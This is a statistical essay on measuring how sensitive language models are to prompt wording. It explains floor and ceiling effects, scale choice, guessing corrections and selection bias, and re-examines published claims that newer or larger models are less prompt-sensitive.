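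Cohen's h doesn't remove the floor effect if researchers calculate it for each question and average the absolute values, as Ackerman and colleagues do. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this average divided by π was 0.06 for Flan-T5-XXL and 0.15 for Llama 3 70B. But their accuracies were 13 and 37 percent, so a × (1 − a), where a is accuracy, was about twice as large for Llama 3. Low accuracy could account for most of Flan-T5's apparent robustness on this dataset.

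### Correcting for guessing

A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, which the drop rate ignores. A fall from 95 percent to guessing gives a drop rate of 0.74 with four options but only 0.47 with two, although in both cases the model has lost everything it knew. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection 1:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g),

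where g is one divided by the number of options. This is what it does to the two models in the opening example:

| Correction | Accuracy retained, older model | Accuracy retained, newer model | Odds ratio, older model | Odds ratio, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Four options | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Two options | 0 | 0.91 | infinite | 2.6 |

If there were only two options, the older model would do no better than guessing with the poor prompt. Its corrected odds would fall to zero, making it the more sensitive model by the odds ratio too. The proportional growth in errors would stay the same, because the correction divides both error rates by the same number.

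The correction assumes that a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. Real models may instead rule out some options or give a reply that the scoring program can't read. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on QNLI, a task with two possible answers, the open chat model Vicuna had an average drop rate of 0.87. Its accuracy under the altered prompts therefore averaged at most 13 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Vicuna probably often failed to reply with either label, in which case much of the measured drop came from formatting.

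### A logistic model of questions and prompts

Instead of comparing two benchmark scores, a researcher can model the log-odds for each question under each prompt:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness of the question + effect of the prompt + interaction of question and prompt.

Ability is a single number for the tested model, and the effects of questions and prompts are deviations from it. The interaction between question and prompt allows a prompt to help with one question and harm another. Without the interaction, this is the Rasch model, which Maia Polo and colleagues use in the simplest version of PromptEval.

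The prompt standard deviation is the standard deviation of the prompt effects. If it is 0.3, a prompt one standard deviation below average divides the odds of a correct answer by e^0.3, or 1.35. This lowers a 50 percent chance to 43 percent and a 95 percent chance to 93 percent. Two models with the same prompt standard deviation are equally sensitive on the log-odds scale, even if their benchmark scores vary by different amounts across prompts.

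The interaction matters just as much to a user with a single question. Suppose the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the interactions have a standard deviation of 0.9. Benchmark scores would hardly differ between prompts, because the interactions mostly cancel in the average. But the log-odds for any one question would vary across prompts with a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.92. A study that reports only the prompt standard deviation would miss nearly all of this variation. Estimating the interaction takes repeated runs, because a single run can't separate it from chance.

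Zhang and colleagues tested whether irrelevant context shifts GPT-5.4's log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. They estimated a common shift with the Mantel–Haenszel method, which pools odds ratios across tables, here one per question. The estimate was −0.19, which means the context reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 17 percent. They then ran 200 simulations in which every question received exactly this shift. The correlation between a question's uncertainty and the squared change in its result stayed between −0.02 and 0.04 in the simulations, but was 0.21 in the observed data. A single shift therefore doesn't describe the data, and a model for such data needs an interaction between context and question.

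An odds ratio calculated from benchmark scores usually understates a prompt's effect on individual questions. Suppose a prompt lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every question, which is an odds ratio of 2.72 per question. If a model has an 80 percent chance on every question, its accuracy falls to 59.5 percent, and the odds ratio calculated from its scores is also 2.72. But if its chance is 98 percent on half of the questions and 62 percent on the others, its accuracy falls from 80 to 66 percent, and the odds ratio is only 2.05. Two models can have the same accuracy and respond equally to the prompt on every question, yet have different odds ratios. Fitting the logistic model to the individual results avoids this problem.

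### When a prompt produces no errors

If a model answers all 500 questions correctly under one prompt, the odds are 500 to 0 and the log-odds are infinite. Software that looks for the best-fitting prompt effect then keeps increasing its estimate until it reaches a stopping limit, and the prompt standard deviation becomes meaningless.

A common remedy, which Zhang and colleagues also use, is to add half a success and half a failure:

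ln((correct answers + 0.5) / (wrong answers + 0.5)).

With 500 questions, this gives log-odds of 6.9 for no errors and 5.8 for one error. That one error lowers the log-odds by 1.1, while the newer model's fall from 97 to 93 percent lowers them by 0.89. The value for a perfect score also depends on the size of the test, and would be 7.6 with 1,000 questions. The remedy makes the calculation possible but adds no information about the model's errors.

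Another option is to assume that prompt effects follow a normal distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The data determine the result if the model makes enough errors, but if it makes only a handful, the assumptions about the distribution can largely determine it. A small prompt standard deviation for a nearly perfect model may therefore reflect those assumptions more than the model's behaviour.

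The uncertainty is already considerable at 97 percent. With 500 questions per prompt and independent results, the difference between the two models' log odds ratios in the opening example is only 1.4 times its standard error. The difference in points lost is 1.8 times its standard error. Neither is significant at the usual 5 percent level. (Using the same questions for both prompts would normally make the comparison more precise.)

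### Why a change of scale can reverse a trend

If newer models are less sensitive to prompts, then prompt and model interact, meaning that the effect of the prompt depends on the model. Psychologists have known for decades that such interactions can depend on the measurement scale.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, uses an invented memory experiment to show that a larger drop in recall in one condition doesn't necessarily mean faster forgetting in that condition. The experiment measures the probability of a correct response, while forgetting is a loss in the quality of the stored information. Loftus draws four curves that could relate the two. With two of them, forgetting is faster in the condition where recall drops more. With the third it is equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth it is slower. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help unless its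 exact form is also known.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre trip, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but from 60 to 70 km/h saves only 14. Whether the two changes are equal depends on whether we measure speed or time.

They also found that psychologists rarely consider the problem. Of 66 significant interactions in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, only four would have remained under every change of scale. When they asked 100 students and researchers to judge conclusions from invented experiments, only four correctly identified an interaction that a change of scale could remove. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list binary outcomes and scales with floor and ceiling effects among the situations where the problem arises. Benchmark accuracy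 has both features.

A company that counts its daily errors can ignore the choice of scale, because it cares about the accuracy points lost when a prompt is reworded. The choice becomes a problem when someone infers from a smaller loss that wording has less influence on the newer model.

### Trends that survive every scale

If the newer model's scores lie within the older model's range, the newer model is less sensitive on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. Suppose that switching from a good prompt to a poor one lowers the older model's accuracy from 90 to 70 percent and the newer model's from 88 to 80. Any scale that rises with accuracy must put 70 and 90 further apart than 80 and 88, because the smaller interval lies inside the larger one. The older model is better with the good prompt and worse with the poor one, which Loftus calls a crossover interaction.

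Most newer models are more accurate with both prompts, and then whether they look less sensitive depends on the scale. If an older model falls from 90 to 70 percent and a newer one falls from 95 to 85 percent, the newer model loses half as many points and has a slightly lower odds ratio (3.4 instead of 3.9), but both models' errors triple. A scale that stretches the region above 90 percent even more would make the newer model look more sensitive.

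The exception is a newer model whose accuracy doesn't change between prompts, since a difference of zero stays zero on any scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues treat such cases as borderline, because a test near the ceiling can easily miss a small difference.

For steadily improving models, requiring a finding of lower sensitivity to hold on every conceivable scale is therefore usually too strict. A more practical standard is that it holds on every scale someone might reasonably defend. If the newer model in the opening example had fallen only from 97 to 96.5 percent, it would have been less sensitive on all four scales, with both its errors and its odds changing by a factor of 1.17. But reliably measuring a half-point drop would take thousands of questions.

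### Choosing equally hard questions for each model

When two models start from the same accuracy, the choice of scale doesn't change which one is more sensitive. If both score 70 percent with the good prompt and one falls to 60 while the other falls to 65, the first is more sensitive on every scale, because the range from 70 to 60 contains the range from 70 to 65.

Such pairs sometimes occur by chance. Ackerman and colleagues had models judge whether short statements were abusive towards a social group, and five of the seven models scored between 79 and 81 percent on the original statements. Among these five, the average absolute value of Cohen's h (divided by π) was 0.07 for Llama 3 70B and 0.16 for Llama 2 13B. Their accuracies differed by only one point, which can't explain why the newer model's results changed less than half as much. But Llama 3 70B is also more than five times as large,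 so its size may have mattered more than its release date.

When two models differ in accuracy, a researcher can choose questions separately for each one. Each model first answers a large pool of questions many times under a mixture of prompts. The researcher keeps the questions that the model answers correctly between 30 and 70 percent of the time, then measures its prompt sensitivity on those. Within that range, a × (1 − a) stays between 0.21 and 0.25, so neither model has much more room to vary than the other.

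But the older model's uncertain questions might be school arithmetic and the newer model's might be graduate physics. If the newer model changes its answers less often, that could be because physics questions leave less room for misreading. Matching the questions by subject, length and answer format reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

A task with adjustable difficulty would be better. In Jiang and Zhai's problems about people standing in a line, for example, a researcher could lengthen the line for each model until it was right about 70 percent of the time. The kind of question and the rewordings would stay the same. The models would still face lines of different lengths, and the result would apply only to that task.

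### Why selection and measurement need separate runs

Selecting questions by a model's past errors causes regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose that under any prompt a model has a 95 percent chance of solving each of 900 easy questions and a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 hard ones. In one run, it will fail about 95 questions, 45 easy and 50 hard. If a researcher retests the model on only those 95 with a new prompt, it will solve about 71 percent of them. The new prompt will seem to have raised accuracy on those questions from 0 to 71 percent, although prompts have no effect on this model.

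The researcher can avoid this error by using the first run only to select the questions, then running both prompts again on those questions. Each prompt will score about 71 percent. The new results will still disagree on about 31 percent of the questions, but two new runs of the same prompt would disagree just as often, so the researcher can recognize the disagreement as chance.

The bias can be large. In Zhang and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GPQA Diamond, the tenth of questions that suffered most from irrelevant context lost 26.1 percentage points on average when the same runs were used to select and measure them, but 10.2 points when separate runs were used.

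They used the same idea to estimate the size of an effect on single questions. Squaring a noisy difference gives a positive number on average, even when the true difference is zero. So they split the runs into two halves, calculated the difference in each and multiplied the two results. Chance errors in the halves are independent and cancel out on average, which leaves the square of the true difference. The correlation between a question's uncertainty and the size of its change was 0.66 with ordinary squares, compared with the 0.21 mentioned above with separate runs.

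New runs are also needed to check that the questions are equally hard for the two models. When the questions are run again, each model's success rate moves back towards its own average, which is higher for the newer model. The newer model may therefore score higher in the new runs even if the two models' success rates matched during selection.

Selecting prompts can cause a similar bias. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts of each type and altered only the three that scored best. If those high scores were partly due to luck with the particular questions, even harmless changes would have lowered them somewhat.

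Selecting questions by one model's errors and using them for all models is equally misleading. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures that the image classifier ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary pictures came with at least 8 additional points on ImageNet-A. The pictures had been hard mainly for ResNet-50 and weaker models, so someone who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that robustness had suddenly improved.

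### Deviation from the usual relation

Taori and colleagues also developed a way to compare how well image classifiers of different accuracy perform on pictures from a new source. Suppose one model falls from 80 to 75 percent on the new pictures and another from 90 to 76. The second scores higher on the new pictures, but it also started higher. The researchers therefore measured how much better a model does on the new pictures than its ordinary accuracy would predict, and called this difference effective robustness.

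To calculate it, they took 78 standard models, converted both accuracies of each to log-odds and fitted a straight line. For any other model, the line predicts an accuracy on the new pictures, and

effective robustness = actual accuracy − predicted accuracy.

The same method would work for prompts. Suppose a certain poor prompt typically lowers the log-odds by 0.5 across a large group of reference models. The line predicts 47.6 percent for the older model in the opening example and 95.1 percent for the newer one. Their actual scores were 50 and 93 percent, so the older model did 2.4 points better than predicted and the newer one 2.1 points worse.

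This method doesn't have to assume that a prompt shifts every model's log-odds equally, because the fitted line can have any slope. But it still requires choosing a scale. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared several scales and found that log-odds gave the straightest line. For one set of images, the line explained 99.8 percent of the variation between models, compared with 98.1 percent for raw accuracies. Even this small difference in fit matters when the deviations from the line are only a percentage point or two.

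On the main new test set, the line fitted the standard models almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to make classifiers more robust didn't lift them above it, so much of the apparent progress in robustness was higher accuracy. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more images, which gained at most about 2 points.

A positive deviation isn't always an improvement. In one test, Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame from a set of neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people, much as prompt variants mean the same thing. Models trained to resist deliberate image manipulation did 6.7 points better than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But their accuracy on the worst frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same type of model without this training. They were above the line because their ordinary accuracy had fallen even more.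 Training a language model to answer consistently could have the same result, so a study should also report the accuracy under the poor prompt.

The choice of reference models is crucial when measuring a trend over time. If they include the newest models and these have all become less sensitive, the line will partly follow them and hide the improvement. If they include only older models, the line has to extend to accuracies that few of those models reached. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the reference group for image classifiers as models trained on the same dataset, ImageNet, but language models from different years have no common training dataset.

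Some small new models are about as accurate as large models from a few years earlier. A researcher could partly solve the problem by comparing such pairs on the same questions and prompts, without extending the line or choosing different questions for each model. The pairs would still differ in size as well as age, so the study should also include old and new models of similar size.

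## What published trend claims show once accuracy is considered

Most published claims about falling prompt sensitivity compare models of different accuracy. Some studies report enough numbers to estimate how much the difference in accuracy alone would have changed sensitivity. The corrections below are calculated from published figures, so any scoring errors or random variation in those figures carry over.

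### Larger models and PSS

Zhuo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger models are more robust to prompts. They tested eight open models on four benchmarks, but average robustness didn't rise steadily with model size. Llama3-70B-Instruct was the most robust model, followed by two small ones, InternLM2-7B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct. Three Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes were about equally sensitive.

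On the three easier benchmarks, PSS fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. Accuracy alone can produce this pattern. If every model had a brittleness share of 20 percent, PSS would still fall from 0.084 at 70 percent accuracy to 0.064 at 80 percent and 0.036 at 90 percent.

For HumanEval, the article gives both figures for five models. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Mean accuracy | PSS | Brittleness share |
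|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 0.15 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 0.14 | 39% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70.8% | 0.07 | 17% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 57.9% | 0.15 | 31% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 54.7% | 0.10 | 20% |

The two Llama models are the only pair here that differs mainly in size. PSS is 30 percent lower for the larger model, but its higher accuracy alone would have lowered PSS from 0.10 to 0.083. The rest of the drop, from 0.083 to 0.07, could easily be chance, because HumanEval has only 164 problems.

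The table also contains differences that accuracy can't explain. Qwen1.5-72B is about as large as Llama3-70B, but Qwen1.5-72B's share is almost twice as high. GPT-4o and Qwen1.5-72B have the same PSS, although GPT-4o's higher accuracy left it less room to vary. Correcting for accuracy therefore makes the two commercial models, the most accurate in the comparison, look worse.

Zhuo and colleagues also added worked examples to the prompts of four Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 110 billion parameters. The four were about equally sensitive on CommonsenseQA without examples, but the larger models became less sensitive than the smaller ones once examples were added. On ARC-Challenge, sensitivity fell noticeably even though accuracy hardly improved. This looks like a real gain in robustness, but near the ceiling even a small gain in accuracy can lower PSS considerably. If the brittleness share stayed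 the same, an increase in accuracy from 93 to 95 percent would lower PSS by about 27 percent.

### Quality scores instead of correct answers

PSS also works with scores between 0 and 1. Zhuo and colleagues used it on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, where GPT-4 compared each response with one from a reference model. They tested each request in its original wording and two rewritten versions.

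| Comparison | PSS, AlpacaEval 2.0 | PSS, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B to 70B | 0.013 to 0.016 | 0.266 to 0.258 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat, 14B to 72B | 0.022 to 0.036 | 0.249 to 0.250 |

Model size made almost no difference to sensitivity on Arena-Hard, and on AlpacaEval the larger model of each pair was slightly more sensitive. Rewording a request on Arena-Hard changed the score nearly as much as switching between the 8B and 70B Llama models, whose responses differed in quality by 0.275 on average. Some of this variation probably comes from the judge, whose verdicts can change even when nothing else does.

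Scores like these can also have a floor, because a model that almost always loses to the reference gets nearly the same score under every wording. Variation in yes-or-no behaviours is limited too. If a model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests, averaged across two wordings, the wordings can disagree on at most 4 percent of them. A newer model that refuses more often will tend to look steadier, whatever the effect of the wording.

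### Image questions in 48 formats

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. They combined four kinds of option labels (such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3/4), four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options. This gave 48 formats, and they tested every model on all of them. They also rotated the options through every position so that a preference for one position, such as the first, couldn't distort the results.

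To test the effect of model size, the study compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on V\*Bench, a set of 192 questions about high-resolution pictures. The two right-hand columns of the table are calculated. The expected spread assumes that the formats shift the log-odds of both models in a family by the same amount.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest score | Spread | Expected spread | Range in log-odds |
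|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4% | 72.65–81.71% | 9.1 points | | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.5% | 78.85–81.54% | 2.7 points | 8.1 points | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.4% | 32.31–36.25% | 3.9 points | | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 41.78–47.65% | 5.9 points | 4.3 points | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 59.7% | 57.21–61.41% | 4.2 points | | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 70.1% | 67.61–71.81% | 4.2 points | 3.7 points | 0.20 |

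(The article's text puts the deviation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 7.1 points, which doesn't match the lowest and highest scores in its own table.)

The larger Qwen model was less sensitive to these formats than the smaller one. Its higher accuracy explains only about one point of the drop in spread from 9.1 to 2.7. Its scores also lie entirely within the smaller model's range, so its spread is smaller on every scale that rises with accuracy. The smaller model scored higher in 7 of the 48 formats.

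Gemma shows the opposite trend, but the smaller model's low spread is hard to interpret because its accuracy was close to that of a model that always picks the same label. Such a model would be right once in every full rotation of the options, which gives an accuracy of 32.2 percent on V\*Bench. Gemma-3-4B's scores ranged from 32.3 to 36.3 percent, so it had little accuracy above that level for a poor format to reduce.

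Correcting for guessing reverses the Gemma trend. On a scale where guessing scores zero, the smaller model scores between 0.1 and 6.0 percent depending on the format, and the larger scores between 14 and 23 percent. From its best format to its worst, the smaller model loses nearly all of its score above guessing, while the larger loses a little over a third. These scores are so close to guessing that neither the original trend nor its reversal is reliable.

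The two GPT-5.2 models had the same spread, although the larger model's higher accuracy alone should have reduced its spread by half a point. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that size doesn't guarantee stability, and all three pairs are consistent with that.

### Two generations at similar accuracy

No study in this section was designed to compare generations at equal accuracy, but the image-question data contain two pairs of models that come close to such a comparison. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL both have language models with 7 billion parameters, and Phi-3.5 and Phi-4 both have 3.8 billion. The following figures are for A-OKVQA, a set of 1,145 questions that combine pictures with general knowledge, and cover the 32 formats that separate the options with commas or line breaks. A reply is valid if it consists of one label and nothing else.

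| Model | Year | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Valid replies in the worst format | Correct among valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2024 | 86.8% | 35.8% | 44% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2025 | 88.2% | 85.1% | 100% | 85% |
| Phi-3.5 | 2024 | 81.1% | 69.9% | 85% | 83% |
| Phi-4 | 2025 | 83.0% | 69.5% | 87% | 80% |

The spread in scores across formats fell from 51 points for Qwen2-VL to 3 for Qwen2.5-VL. Their best scores are nearly the same, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The Qwen2-VL scores below 80 percent all come from four formats that put letters between two brackets, such as "(a)". Without these four, Qwen2-VL ranges from 83.6 to 86.8 percent and Qwen2.5-VL from 85.1 to 88.1. Both ranges span 0.26 in log-odds, so the newer model was no less sensitive on the other 28 formats.

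Rosenthal and colleagues trace the problem to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. The tokenizer can merge an opening bracket and a letter into one token, so the letter never appears alone in the prompt. Qwen2-VL lost 18.3 points on average with formats that cause this merging, while Qwen2.5-VL gained 0.9.

The scoring accepted only the bare label and counted "A." or "A)" as wrong, which made the drop in accuracy look like a loss of knowledge. In Qwen2-VL's worst format, more than half of the replies were invalid, but 81 percent of the valid ones were correct. The valid replies may have been to easier questions. Rosenthal and colleagues consider invalid replies a minor factor overall, but such replies account for most of the loss in this format. The newer model would help a user whose software reads only bare labels, though someone reading the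 replies might notice little difference.

Phi's sensitivity rose. The spread grew from 11.2 to 13.5 points, and the standard deviation across the 32 formats rose from 2.0 to 3.6. Phi-4 did badly with Roman numerals, again partly because it gave invalid replies. A researcher could therefore report either a large decline in sensitivity or a moderate rise, depending on which model family they studied.

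Gemma-3-4B was the steadiest of the seven models in the main comparison. Its accuracy on A-OKVQA was lower than that of either Phi model but varied by only 1.5 points across the same 32 formats. Gemma's tokenizer always keeps the label separate, which probably contributes to its stability. Robustness to these formats may therefore depend partly on tokenizer design, which has little to do with a model's size or general ability.

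### Agents from 2024 to 2026

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest comparison over time, testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest are from early 2024 and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are from 2026. The prompt robustness score is the share of its original accuracy that an agent keeps when given five paraphrases of each task, written by GPT-4o. They found that the latest models generally show "modest improvements" on this score.

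This score rises with accuracy, so higher accuracy alone could produce a modest improvement. If paraphrasing divides both agents' odds of success by about 1.35, an older agent with 30 percent accuracy scores 0.80 and a newer one with 75 percent accuracy scores 0.92.

The same example bears on the study's main conclusion, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Accuracy rises by 45 percentage points in the example and the robustness score by only 0.12, but the robustness score started close to its maximum of 1. Its small rise is therefore weak evidence of either stagnation or progress.

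Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent is automatically reliable. They agree that this holds for a perfectly accurate agent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that two equally accurate agents can behave very differently. One may always fail the same tasks, while the other fails different ones each time. This justifies measuring reliability separately, but it doesn't show how much of a trend in the robustness score comes from accuracy.

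One comparison used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors. Removing these tasks raised accuracy considerably but didn't reliably improve robustness, which is measured as a ratio of two accuracies. If an agent fails a faulty task under every wording, removing the task raises both accuracies by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. The comparison therefore can't rule out that accuracy affects the robustness score when agents get better at the remaining tasks.

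A modest difference between two agents' robustness scores on τ-bench could also be due to chance, because only 26 tasks remained. Five runs of the original wording and one run of each paraphrase give 130 results per condition. If all results were independent, the score would have a standard error of about 0.10 at 60 percent accuracy. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces this error only somewhat. GAIA's figures are more reliable because it has 165 tasks.

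The study also found that reasoning models are generally more reliable than other models, although their reliability gains lag behind their accuracy gains. This is weak evidence that training a model to reason reduces prompt sensitivity, because the finding combines several kinds of reliability and doesn't hold accuracy constant.

### Output probabilities

Measures that ignore whether an answer is correct avoid the ceiling on accuracy. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed one that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own responses. For two prompt variants, it takes the response to the first and compares its probability under each prompt:

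difference = |ln(probability under the first prompt / probability under the second prompt)| / number of tokens in the response.

If a one-token response has a probability of 60 percent under its own prompt and 30 percent under the other, the difference in log probability is ln 2, or 0.69. POSIX then repeats the calculation with the response to the second prompt and averages the results over all pairs of variants and all questions.

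The study created 60 variants of each question, split equally among spelling errors, new templates and paraphrases. The POSIX values below are for a mixture of all three types, on MMLU and on Alpaca, a collection of open-ended requests.

| Comparison | MMLU | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 0.60 to 1.13 | 0.36 to 0.45 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 13B | 0.82 to 0.68 | 0.27 to 0.25 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B to 13B | 0.44 to 0.44 | 0.50 to 0.46 |
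| Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B | 0.82 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.24 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat to Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.44 to 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.36 |

Prompt sensitivity doesn't change consistently with model size or generation, and the trend also depends on how the prompt is varied. From Llama 2 7B to 13B, sensitivity to paraphrases on MMLU fell from 0.16 to 0.09, but sensitivity to templates rose slightly, from 1.12 to 1.16. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that more parameters don't necessarily make a model less sensitive.

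These results rule out a universal decline on this measure, but confidence distorts POSIX much as accuracy distorts PSS. Suppose a new wording lowers the log-odds of a one-token answer by 1 and the model still gives that answer:

| Probability before | Probability after | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.16 |
| 99% | 97% | 0.02 |

(At 46 percent, the answer can still be the most probable one if the others share the rest.) The log-odds change by the same amount in every row, but the probability barely changes when the model is very confident. A model that has become more confident can therefore look less sensitive, even if its answer is wrong.

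When the answer changes between prompts, greater confidence raises POSIX. For example, a model answering a two-option question might give its preferred option a probability of 60 percent under each of two prompts, but prefer a different option each time. The log-probability of either option then differs between the prompts by ln(60 / 40), or 0.41. At 99 percent confidence, the difference is ln(99 / 1), or 4.6. Because greater confidence lowers POSIX when the answer stays the same, its overall effect depends on how many answers change and how many don't.

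This could explain some of the differences between base models and their chat versions. On Alpaca, POSIX rose from 0.27 for Llama 2 7B to 0.50 for the chat version. The additional training may have made the model more sensitive, or it may have concentrated probability on fewer phrasings of a response, making a response to one prompt less likely under another.

Formatting can also affect the values for MMLU. The models generated five tokens per question, although the answer is a single letter, so the calculation includes any text after the letter. A new template may change that text without changing the answer, which could be one reason why templates had by far the largest effect on MMLU.

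### Interactions between words

Qin and colleagues found a clearer trend with size. They tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU with five templates that differed only in small details such as capitalization and separators. Within each series, the larger models were less sensitive. The trend also held for open-ended tasks and for paraphrases.

They start from the log-odds of the correct answer, which have no upper limit. They then hide some of the words in the question and its options to see how combinations of words contribute. For a pair of words, the interaction is

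score with both words − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither.

In an invented example, the log-odds that a model interprets "green hand" as "beginner" are 2.0 with both words, −0.5 with only "green", −0.8 with only "hand" and −1.0 with neither. The interaction is 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 2.3, so most of the effect comes from combining the two words. The same principle applies to larger groups of words.

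To compare two templates, the researchers rescale the interactions so that the strongest has a size of 1 and keep those above 0.1. They then divide each interaction's change between templates by the average of its two sizes to get its relative change. In the question about animals that don't lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61 when "Answers" became "ANSWERS", a relative change of 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, a relative change of 2. Any change of sign gives this value, which is the highest possible.

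The average instability of interactions across all questions and templates ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An interaction that shrank to 22 percent of its original size would score 1.27, so even the steadiest model's interactions changed a lot. Most of the strong interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, so users may not notice greater stability on this measure.

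Confidence doesn't create the same ceiling here as in POSIX. If a model became more confident by doubling all its log-odds, every interaction would double, and the rescaling would cancel the change. The result is therefore better evidence for a real effect of model size than a falling PSS is.

Accuracy could still play an indirect role. If a model knows the answer, a few strong interactions may dominate, and the weak ones fall below the threshold of 0.1. If it doesn't know the answer, even its strongest interaction may be weak, letting many unreliable ones pass the threshold. The less accurate model would then look more sensitive even without a ceiling effect. Comparing a small and a large model on questions that both answer with similar confidence would test this explanation.

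Qin and colleagues also checked their measure against consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer under every template. As expected, models with less stable interactions were less consistent. But accuracy also affects consistency, so the correlation doesn't show that the measure is independent of accuracy.

Their results also suggest that sensitivity won't necessarily keep falling as models develop. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models from the same family, even when the number of active parameters was similar. The researchers suspect that different templates send the same question through different parts of the network. If developers make models larger but also switch to this design, the added sensitivity from the design could cancel the reduction from size.

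### Real improvement or artifact

The strongest evidence of a real improvement comes from comparisons in which accuracy should have made little difference. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's scores varied much less than the 7B version's, although their best scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In *Brittlebench*, the two commercial models had lower brittleness shares than open models of similar accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' *The Illusion of Robustness* found that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 far more stable than its small gain in accuracy would predict, though the paper tested irrelevant context rather than wording. Qin and colleagues' finding covers many more models and doesn't depend on counting correct answers.

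The best evidence that some apparent improvements in prompt sensitivity are artifacts is that they nearly disappear after a simple correction. Accuracy accounts for more than half of the difference in PSS between the two Llama 3 models on HumanEval. Most of the gain from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL comes from four formats in which the older model often failed to return a bare label. Hua and colleagues found that most of Llama 2's variation disappeared when a judge replaced rigid scoring.

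Both explanations are therefore correct for some models. The evidence that larger models are less sensitive is better than the evidence that newer ones are, because size comparisons can stay within one series, whereas newer models usually differ from older ones in accuracy, training and formatting habits all at once. The two same-size pairs on A-OKVQA avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict and cover only two families.

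Results from an easy benchmark may also not carry over to a harder one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy varied by only 3.0 points across prompt formats on A-OKVQA, where it averaged about 87 percent. On V\*Bench, where it averaged 77 percent, the spread was 9.1 points. The lower accuracy alone would have raised the spread to only about 4.6 points. V\*Bench also has fewer questions, and its spread was measured over 16 more formats. Both widen the spread, so the model may not be that much more sensitive there. Still, the A-OKVQA scores alone gave little reason to expect that changing the labels and punctuation could lower the same model's accuracy by 9 points on another benchmark.
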